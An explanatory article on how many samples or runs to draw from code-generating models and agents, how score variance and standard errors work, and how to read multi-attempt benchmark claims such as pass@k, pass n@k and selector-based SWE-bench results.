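Reset-and-Discard uses only how often the model has failed at a problem, although the failed programs contain more information. EffiCode, which Han, Kim and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5 in *On Sample-Efficient Code Generation* (2023), looks in the programs for signs that the model can solve the problem. Once a problem has ten samples, EffiCode gives it low priority if more than 70% of the samples so far have syntax errors, or if the samples look unlike the correct programs that the model has written for other problems. Low-priority problems still get samples, but with a tenth of the weight.

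EffiCode also checks each program line by line during generation and stops as soon as it finds a syntax error that later lines can't repair. The frequency of such errors limits the saving, and Han and colleagues cite a figure of about 11% for AlphaCode's Python programs.

On 151 contest problems that GPT-3.5 solved in fewer than 10% of its samples, the method matched the score of drawing 100 samples per problem while using 16% fewer samples. That saving is modest for a method with several settings to tune. The method also needs ten samples before it makes any judgment, so it would not help a developer who draws only three or five.

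A team can also vary the source of the samples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, explain why with two problems and two configurations, where a configuration is a choice of model, temperature, prompt and programming language. Each configuration solves one problem with probability 10% and the other with probability 1%. Ten samples from one configuration solve 37.3% of the problems on average:

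$$\frac{(1 - 0.9^{10}) + (1 - 0.99^{10})}{2} = 37.3\%$$

Five samples from each solve 43.8%, because neither problem depends entirely on the configuration that is bad at it:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \times 0.99^5 = 43.8\%$$

The OSCA algorithm learns a mix of configurations from a set of training problems. It draws 50 samples per problem from every configuration to estimate success rates. Then it starts from a random mix and moves one sample at a time from one configuration to another, as long as the move raises the predicted pass@k.

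The LiveCodeBench experiment used 305 older problems for training and 205 newer ones for testing, with GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a DeepSeek model at several temperatures, in Python and C++. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Samples per problem | Leaderboard default | Best single configuration | Even mix | Learned mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.1 | 48.9 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 64.4 | 72.0 |
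| 8 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| 512 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 88.9 | 87.7 |

Four samples from the learned mix of configurations solved more problems than 512 from the best single configuration. The learned mix has its largest advantage over an even mix when samples are few, as they are for most developers, and has no advantage by 512 samples. An even mix can do worse than the default setting. On LiveBench, a set of questions on mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis, two samples from an even mix solved 34.3%, against 46.0% for the default setting.

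On LiveBench, most of the benefit disappeared when Zhang and colleagues let the algorithm mix only temperatures or only models. If the models' temperature is fixed, a team can mix only models, prompts and languages. The method also helped agents, but less. On SWE-bench Lite, the researchers applied it to the step that writes patches and matched or exceeded the default's score with a third of the samples.

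All these are oracle scores, so a selector would have to pick the right program from a more varied set. OSCA also treats every sample as equally expensive, although Zhang and colleagues note that weights could correct for price. With prices included, the marginal-cost rule extends to several configurations, and the next sample should come from whichever one adds a solved task at the lowest cost. Training on fifty samples from each of the 54 possible combinations for each of 305 problems would take more than 800,000 samples, but on LiveBench about a quarter of the samples per configuration gave almost the same result.

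### Where published counts come from

Published studies often choose their sample counts for reasons other than the trade-off between success rate and generation cost, so a developer should know why a study used a given count before copying it.

Expense is a common reason for drawing only one sample. *SWE-agent* bases its main score on one run for this reason. Its limit was $4 per task, so one run over the 2,294 tasks of the full SWE-bench could cost up to $9,176. That justifies a single run on a research budget, but a second run could still be good value for someone with a single bug. The original SWE-bench evaluation also produced one patch per task, according to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), and always picked the most probable token, so a second patch would have been almost the same. The audit notes that the original paper reports no inference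 costs, so readers can't calculate from it what another attempt would have cost per solved task.

*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* uses 5, 10 or 20 attempts depending on the task, with 10 for repairing repositories. The stated reason is to keep the sets small enough for a person to inspect and to limit the cost of generating and checking them. Small sets suit the paper's purpose, because it counts how many different useful answers a user receives, and a user can't compare a hundred patches. A team that checks patches with tests would not need to limit the number to what a person can inspect.

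*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* uses 18 samples, which matches the number of prompt variants in another part of the experiment. The paper later measured a curve of the score delivered after selection, so the marginal-cost rule applies directly. Going from one sample to four takes about 66 more samples for each additional solved problem, going from four to eight takes about 210, and going from eight to 18 takes about 1,700. The curve supports four samples for most purposes and eight when a solved problem is worth a few hundred samples, but it gives little support to 18.

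The paper adds that providers usually advise against larger numbers because quality may suffer, and that Gemini returns at most eight outputs. Such a cap limits a single request, not the total number of samples, and drawing more independent samples doesn't lower their quality.

Studies that measure average scores often use three or five runs. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of issues from robot software, ran five agent setups three times on 236 tasks, with a limit of $20 per attempt for the setups that used Claude Code. Three runs of one such setup could cost up to $14,160. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) averages five runs per model and also reports pass@2. These run counts make the averages more precise, but they aren't recommendations for how many patches a developer should request.

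The cost curves that do exist give some support to small counts. With a fixed count, the rule gives the following results for three agents, where a unit is the cost of one run:

| Agent and tasks | Value 20 units | Value 40 units | Value 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, 300 repository issues | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, auditing tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |

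Three samples are therefore a reasonable default when a solved task is worth about 40 to 60 runs. Five are reasonable when it is worth more, about 88 runs for GLM-5.1 and 100 for Claude Opus 5.5. The auditing results imply that going from five samples to eight takes about 150 runs per additional solved task. The figures for Claude are rough because the scores are whole percentages.

A reliable verifier changes the best number of samples most for strong agents, because they leave few tasks to retry. With sampling stopped at the first success, the last three of Claude's eight auditing attempts took only about 22 runs per additional solved task, so a limit of eight makes sense if a solved task is worth 40 runs. But even with this stopping rule, attempts 9 through 16 on each task by Sunkaraneni and colleagues' agent would have taken about 840 runs per additional solved task.

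## Repeating runs to make an average score precise

Researchers also repeat runs to measure pass@1 more precisely, although most papers on agents still rely on a single run per task.

### How much a score moves between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three open models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. The researchers ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 agent runs.

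The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. With the R2E-Gym harness, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one run from the average, is a better measure of variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged system differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain in a single rerun after a prompt edit is weak evidence that the edit helped.

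At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six comparisons and the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent harness also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at 0 as at its recommended temperature.

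### Why identical runs diverge

An agent's run is one growing text, and the model reads all of it before choosing each token. Once a single token differs between two runs, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. The agents then run different commands, read different output and may end up with different patches.

Repeated runs usually diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token after the shared prompt at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it came at the ninth token at temperature 0.6 and at the 32nd at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delays the divergence, but this hardly matters because an agent's run is so long.

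In one task, the agent had to make Django's Paginator class easier to loop over. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then planned to search for the class, and the other planned to look through Django's source code. The first run searched a single file whose path it had guessed, and the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first inserted its new method where it broke the Python syntax, and only the second solved the task.

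### How many runs a comparison needs

The average of n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single run's score. The difference between two systems' averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). To detect a real difference d reliably, a team needs enough runs to make d a sufficient multiple of that noise. This gives the number of runs per system:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_a + z_b)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

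The false-alarm rate determines z_a, which is 1.96 if the team accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good systems. The power, meaning the chance of noticing a real difference of size d, determines z_b, which is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With s = 1.5 and d = 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, so each system needs nine runs. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from the experiment:

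| Difference to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. At $2.33 per task per run, as in the earlier cost example, running two systems nine times each on 500 tasks costs about $21,000, and running them 36 times each costs about $84,000. A team that wants to detect a real 2-point difference 95% of the time needs 15 runs per system instead of nine.

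The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Scores from eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test for this, although ten runs are too few to detect small departures from it. Scores that add up results from 500 separate tasks should roughly follow a bell curve anyway.

A team can estimate s without running the whole benchmark many times. A task with success rate p adds p(1 − p), or p − p², to the variance of the number of tasks solved. Averaged over tasks, this is pass@1 minus pass^2, which is also the gain from a second attempt. With N tasks,

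$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\text{pass@}2 - \text{pass@}1}{N}}$$

A second attempt at temperature 0.1 raised the small agent's success rate in the Devstral experiments from 43.2% to 54.6%, which implies that its single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. OpenHands with GPT-5 gained 6.4 points from a second attempt, which implies a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A system that gains more from retries is therefore also harder to measure precisely.

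### The part of the error that more runs cannot remove

The run-count formula is for comparing systems on these 500 tasks, but most readers want to know how a system would do on similar tasks outside the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection. On that view, a benchmark may contain unusually easy tasks by chance, and repeating the runs can't correct that.

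The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For N tasks with m runs each, its square is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{m}\right]$$

Var(p) is the variance of the success rates across tasks, and the bar marks an average over tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. Take 500 tasks with an average success rate of 50%, a task variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.13:

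| Runs per task | Attempts in total | Error from run noise alone | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| no limit | – | 0 | 1.5 |

Going from three runs to ten takes 3,500 more attempts and lowers the standard error by only 0.2 points. One attempt at each of 1,500 different tasks would give a standard error of 1.3 points, which is lower than any number of runs on the original 500 tasks can reach.

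New tasks always reduce the error more than the same number of new runs, but someone has to write and check them. If preparing a task costs a and one run costs c, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each task

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{\operatorname{Var}(p)}}$$

times. Suppose a developer paid $90 an hour needs two hours per task and a run costs $2.33. A benchmark built to test one system should then run each task about nine times. If twenty systems share the benchmark, preparation costs each of them $9 per task, and two runs are enough.

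Miller advises against lowering the temperature to avoid repeated runs, and gives an example with true/false questions. If the chance of a right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the task variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets every question with a chance above one half right and all the others wrong. The run variance disappears, but the task variance triples to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, but repeating the runs no longer reduces any of it.

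Groups of related tasks add to the error too. Miller measured this on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Answers to questions on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so the standard error was three times as large as an estimate that ignored the groups. A benchmark that takes many bug reports from one repository may have the same problem.

Published standard errors do not always include the variation between tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks for agents. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of runs, they are 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic attributes the larger errors to the tasks, two thirds of which a given model solves either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A researcher learns little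 from repeating runs on such tasks.

The method of calculation may also explain much of the gap. Treating all 990 attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, or 1.9 points for the model with 660 attempts. These figures match the published range. Miller warns against this calculation because ten attempts at one task can't be counted as ten separate tasks. If success rates varied across tasks as they do in the 500-task example, the standard error on 66 tasks with 15 runs each would be about 4.4 points, close to the figure for the science tasks.

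### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

If two systems attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy benchmark raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The square of the standard error of the difference between systems A and B is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_A - p_B) + \frac{\overline{p_A(1-p_A)} + \overline{p_B(1-p_B)}}{m}\right]$$

The first term is small when the same tasks are hard for both systems. The next table applies this to two systems like the one in the 500-task example. A correlation of 1 means the systems' success rates rise and fall together perfectly from task to task.

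| Runs per task | Different tasks for each system | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | Same tasks, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| no limit | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Repeated runs therefore improve a comparison more than they improve a single score. At a correlation of 0.8, running each task ten times instead of once halves the standard error of the difference, but lowers the standard error of one system's score only from 2.2 to 1.6 points. Two versions of one agent probably have highly correlated results, so a team testing a small change has good reason to repeat runs on the tasks it already has. The team has to calculate the difference task by task to get this benefit. Combining two separately published standard errors gives the larger values in the column for different tasks.

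Miller also calculates how many tasks a benchmark needs to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. Assuming no run noise, evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5, Miller gets 969 tasks. That calculation takes the variance of the difference to be 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, so 727 tasks are enough. With run noise included and the variance corrected, going from one run to ten on 198 tasks lowers the smallest difference a team can reliably detect from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 150 tasks.

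### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An average over repeated runs hides whether a system solves the same tasks every time. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, measures this. If c of a task's m attempts pass, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

which is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. A task with three passes in five attempts has 10 possible pairs, of which 3 contain two passes, so its estimate for k = 2 is 30%.

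DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent has a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that, after one success on a randomly chosen task, four more attempts at it would all succeed. That chance is 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2. It matters to a user who plans to run an agent unattended on the same kind of job every day, and it cannot be calculated from pass@1 alone.

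If DeepSWE-preview solved every task 34.4% of the time, it would succeed five times in a row on only 0.5% of them. Its actual Pass^5 is 15.5%, so most of that score comes from tasks it solves almost every time.

A pass^k score is sensitive to single failures when k equals the number of attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one test, AA-AnalystAgent, that uses pass^5 as its score, with five attempts at each of 80 data-analysis tasks. If the model fails one attempt at a task it otherwise always solves, its pass^5 score falls by 1.25 points and its pass@1 score by 0.25 points.

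### How often evaluators repeat runs

Evaluators of coding agents now commonly run each task three to five times. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1 of the index (November 2026), which averages three benchmarks with three attempts per task. An attempt that hits an error, the time limit or a safety refusal scores zero. If the provider blocks the request, the evaluators rerun it up to ten times before recording a zero.

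Anthropic averages over five attempts by default but uses more on some small benchmarks. It also quotes results from public leaderboards and from Proximal, which created FrontierSWE. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on FrontierSWE's engineering tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 267 results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which fits three attempts at each of the 89 tasks.

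| Who ran the test | Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 3 |
| Anthropic | SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10 or 15 |
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 10 or 12 |
| Public leaderboard | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 5 |
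| Public leaderboard | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 |
| Proximal | FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 5 |

Scores on benchmarks this small are still quite noisy after three attempts per task. If the tasks in the Coding Agent Index were as noisy as those in the 500-task example, run noise would give an agent's index score a standard error of about 1.2 points. The scores of two equally good agents would then differ by more than 3.4 points about one time in twenty. With one attempt per task, that gap would be 5.8 points.

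The public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 44.5%, and Anthropic measured 42.0% for the same model in the same harness. With five and fifteen attempts per task and the same assumed noise, two such scores typically differ by about 2.3 points, so a 2.5-point difference is not unusual.

For its broader Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis uses more attempts on some of the smaller sets. It asks each of 3,000 factual questions once, runs the coding tasks three times and attempts 40 physics problems five times. This is a sensible way to allocate a budget, but the physics score is still less precise than the factual one. With a run variance of 0.13, run noise alone adds 0.7 points of error on the 3,000 questions and 2.5 points on the 40 problems.

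Outside coding, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It plots each average score with a range of one standard error on either side. Such a range contains the true value only about two thirds of the time, so a reader who wants 95% confidence has to double its width.

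## Checking and comparing scores that rest on several attempts

A published score of 80% may mean that a single attempt solves 80% of the tasks, that a selector found a working patch among many for 80% of them, or that at least one of many attempts passed on 80%. A reader can find out which by asking six questions:

1. How many candidates did the system generate for each task?
2. How many of them did it submit for scoring?
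3. Who or what picked the submitted ones, and with what information?
4. Did the hidden tests influence the choice?
5. What did everything cost, including the candidates that nobody used?
6. Did the rival system have the same budget?

### Candidates generated and answers submitted

Pass n@k is the average probability that at least one submission is correct when a system generates k candidates per task and submits at most n of them. It is the same as pass@k when n equals k. When n is 1, it is the success rate for a user who receives one answer chosen from k candidates.

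The AlphaCode team used the measure in 2022, and Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, adopted it to compare ways of prompting a model on contest problems. Each problem has public tests, which the system may use to choose its submissions, and private tests, which help decide whether a submission is correct. Suppose a pool holds N programs, of which F pass the public tests and C are correct. The estimate for one problem is

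$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{F}{i}\binom{N-F}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}} \cdot \frac{\binom{F-C}{m}}{\binom{F}{m}}, \qquad m = \min(i, n)$$

The left fraction is the chance that exactly i of the k candidates pass the public tests, and the right fraction is the chance that all m submissions are wrong.

In the earlier example with 3 correct programs in a pool of 10, pass@5 was 0.917. Suppose one of the seven wrong programs also passes the public tests. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 246 contain at least one program that passes these tests. The program submitted from such a group is correct three times in four, so pass 1@5 is 0.732. Pass 2@5 is 0.917 again, because the wrong program can take up only one of the two submissions.

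Pass@k flatters repair loops because it counts a whole loop as one attempt, however many programs the model writes. Zheng and colleagues compared a loop of up to three programs with three independent programs on CodeContests, submitting one program in each case. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Method | Programs generated | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 | 17.0 | 27.8 |
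| Repair loop | up to 3 | 23.1 | 35.4 |
| Independent programs | 3 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| Repair loop with extra reasoning prompts | up to 3 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Compared with a single program, the plain repair loop seems to raise GPT-4o's score by 6.1 points, but it is 4.5 points worse than independent sampling with the same number of programs. For Llama 3.1 405B, the loop remains ahead at an equal number of programs, but its lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.5.

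The best number of repair rounds also depends on the measure. When Zheng and colleagues allowed Llama 3.1 70B more rounds, pass@10 kept rising, since ten longer loops contain more programs. With a budget of 100 programs and 10 submissions, three rounds were best. Longer loops leave fewer fresh starts within that budget, and detailed test reports made the model's successive programs more alike.

Pass n@k counts programs, not tokens, and Zheng and colleagues did not treat the extra call that generates the reasoning as another attempt. They acknowledge that counting tokens would be fairer. An agent may rewrite a file dozens of times in one run, so cost in dollars or tokens is the better basis for comparing agents.

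### Who picked, and what they knew

A score that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds uses the hidden tests to select the attempt. Sunkaraneni and colleagues did not give their selector the hidden test results, which they used only for the final scoring and the oracle score. They also stored all eight patches per task before comparing selection methods, so that every method chose from the same patches.

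OpenAI used pass@1 as its main measure when it tested its o1 models on SWE-bench Verified, because real engineers have to change code without knowing in advance which tests it must pass.

The hidden tests can also influence a score less directly. An agent uses their results if it retries only the tasks it failed, or stops at the first patch that passes them. A team also uses their results if it tries several selectors on a benchmark and publishes the score of the best one, although the effect is usually smaller.

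*SWE-Replay* (2026), which presents a cheaper way to scale up agents' attempts, is a good example of how to disclose sampling and selection. The agents made ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified and five on the larger SWE-bench Pro. The selector dropped every patch that failed the regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and chose among the rest by majority vote. Readers can therefore tell that the scores are pass 1@10 on Verified and pass 1@5 on Pro, and that the selector did not need the hidden tests.

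### Budgets that change the winner

A score should be reported with its cost because more attempts usually raise both. Princeton's leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists both. On the Corebench Hard benchmark, the model scored 42.22% with one agent for $168.99 and 33.33% with another for $127.41. The page also marks whether any other entry offers a better trade between accuracy and cost.

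Models ranked by their scores at one attempt may rank differently at ten. Instruction-tuned models can lose their lead over base models when many attempts are allowed, and on CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash overtook GPT-6 Astra within four attempts.

*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* introduced VTC-Bench in August 2026. The benchmark counts how many different valid results a model produces within k attempts, so a repeated result adds nothing. Its five tasks are designing molecules, repairing security flaws in repositories, writing test inputs that expose bugs, listing possible diagnoses and searching for evidence. The experiment ran four open models at three temperatures, with reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations.

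Of the five tasks, only bug finding had the same leading configuration after one attempt and at the full budget of 5, 10 or 20 attempts. Higher temperatures helped at the full budget. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of different results in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in 25 of those it also lowered the quality of a single attempt.

The repair task has 230 security flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go projects. The agent can read and edit the code but cannot run it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash led at one attempt, fixing 58.8% of the flaws, compared with 49.3% for GLM-4.7. After ten attempts, GLM-4.7 averaged 2.04 different working fixes per flaw and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 1.54. The reversal held when the researchers resampled the tasks 10,000 times. None of the five best configurations at one attempt was among the five best at ten.

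GLM-4.7's score on VTC-Bench does not show that it repairs more flaws within ten attempts, because a model that finds three fixes for one flaw and none for another scores higher than a model that finds one for each. VTC-Bench also treats two patches as different if they change different functions, so an unnecessary edit elsewhere can make a repeated fix count as a new one. The result is useful to an engineer who wants several repairs to compare, but pass@k or the score after selection is more useful to someone who needs one working patch.

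### A comparison worked through

Suppose system A reports 76% as "best of eight" and system B reports 72% from one run, on the same 500 tasks. The phrase "best of eight" has at least three meanings:

- A selector picked one patch from eight, and 76% of the picked patches pass.
- At least one of the eight patches passes on 76% of the tasks, which is an oracle score.
- The developers ran the whole benchmark eight times and published the highest score.

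In the last case, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the highest of eight scores is on average 2.1 points above the mean. A's average would be about 74%, and a 2-point lead over one run of B could easily be due to chance.

In the other two cases, a headline score of 76% is compatible with a single-run success rate for A anywhere between 16% and 76%, as long as the selector does no worse than random picking. If all tasks were equally hard, a success rate of 16.3% per attempt would give a pass@8 of 76%, because 1 − 0.837⁸ is about 0.76. If A solved every task either always or never, its single-run score would also be 76%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' agent gained about 9 points from selection among eight patches, so a single-run score near 67% would be a reasonable guess.

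The reader needs more data to compare the systems fairly. Suppose the developers use the same selector for both systems and publish the figures below. A run of A costs $1 and a run of B costs $4. Comparing a pair of patches in both orders costs $0.16, as in the earlier cost example.

| Basis of comparison | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | 67% for $1.00 | 72% for $4.00 |
| Eight runs each, one patch selected | 76% for $12.48 | 79% for $36.48 |
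| About $4 per task | 73% for $3.48 (3 runs) | 72% for $4.00 (1 run) |
| $12.48 per task | 76% (8 runs) | 77% (3 runs) |

B leads A by 5 points when each system gets one run and by 3 points when each gets eight. At equal cost, their scores are within one point (five tasks) of each other, a gap too small to interpret without repeated measurements. A's 4-point lead in the headline scores came from comparing a $12.48 system with a $4 one.

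A buyer can conclude that B is better for a single run. If the selector works as well on the buyer's own code, neither system is clearly better for the money. The figures don't show which system would do better at $50 per task or on harder tasks. If A's 76% were an oracle score, the right comparison would be with B's pass@8.

### Announcements from 2025 and 2026

Several developers have published a single-attempt score beside a higher one on SWE-bench Verified:

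| System | Single attempt | Several attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's agent | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verdent's agent | 76.1% | 81.2% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's agent | 59.6% | 67.2% | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Trae's agent | 60.6–62.6% | 70.6% | 8.0–10.0 |

When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported scores of 77.2% and 82.0%. The 77.2% is an average over ten trials on all 500 tasks, with a short addition to the prompt telling the model to use its tools as much as possible. For the 82.0%, which Anthropic labelled "high compute", the model made several parallel attempts. The system dropped patches that broke the repository's visible regression tests, and an internal scoring model chose among the rest. Anthropic states that it used no hidden test information. It didn't give the number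 of attempts or their cost, so a reader can't work out what the extra 4.8 points would cost.

Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent, tested the same model. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports 76.1% for pass@1 and 81.2% for pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes. Verdent calls pass@3 closer to how developers work, since they try again when something fails. That is true only if the developer can tell that the attempt failed.

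Verdent's 81.2% and Anthropic's 82.0% measure different things. Anthropic's is the score of the patches its selector chose, while Verdent's is the score a perfect selector would get from three attempts. If the two agents were about equally good, Anthropic probably drew more than three attempts, because no real selector achieves the full gain of a perfect one.

Verdent's table also mixes full results with results from a random subset of 100 tasks, where each task is worth one percentage point. Its agent scored 82% on that subset in one attempt with the model's reasoning switched on. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model, and Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found a gap of up to 1.2% in pass@1 between providers of the same model.

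Google DeepMind's June 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro has separate rows for "single attempt" and "multiple attempts". For the higher score, the agent made several runs and the model rescored them using its own judgement. Google DeepMind notes that xAI's Grok models used a majority vote over 64 answers, but doesn't give the number of runs for Gemini. It describes all Gemini scores as pass@1, including the one from multiple attempts. Here pass@1 means that the system submitted one answer, however many attempts it made. In the notation above, the 67.2% from multiple attempts is pass 1@k with an unknown k.

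Comparing scores from different rows can mislead readers in either direction. aggregoctt's *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, a repost of a press report, compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, an average for single attempts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.2%, a score for selected attempts. Claude leads by 10 points in that comparison, but by 17.6 points between the single-attempt scores and 14.8 points between each model's higher score. Even these figures are rough, because the agents differ. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, warns that developers' own SWE-bench Verified scores are not directly comparable for this reason.

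Trae, another maker of coding agents, announced first place on the benchmark with a score of 70.6% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same post reports 60.6% to 62.6% for a single attempt with that model, so at least 8 points came from the rest of the system.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released code and recorded runs with CodeMonkeys, a system that solved 57.4% of 500 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its pool of candidate patches contained a passing one for 69.8% of the tasks, so its selector failed to choose a passing patch for more than 12% of them. The full run cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per task, and selection accounted for 6% of that. The lab also chose among patches from leading systems and reached 66.2%. Repeating that result on new bugs would require paying to run every system in the group.

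Reports also differ in which harnesses they use to compare models. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports the best result for each of two Claude models across three harnesses. This favours Cognition's competitors, but the scores are maximums, not averages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one harness and the same tools for every model. This is simpler and makes the models easier to compare, though a model may do better in a harness that its developer built for it.

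None of this fixes a benchmark whose tasks have leaked into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this has increasingly happened to SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The 2025 scores above are therefore more useful as examples of disclosure than as measures of ability.

### What a report should state

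A report of a score that rests on several attempts should give:

- pass@1 on the same tasks, with the number of runs behind it and its margin of error;
- the number of candidates generated and submitted per task, written as pass n@k;
- the selection rule, the information it used and any use of hidden test results, including in choosing the rule itself;
- the oracle score for the same candidates;
- the total cost per task, including failed runs and selection;
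- the harness, the sampling settings, the time and step limits, and how the score counts crashes and refusals;
- the rival's score on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, and again at the same cost.
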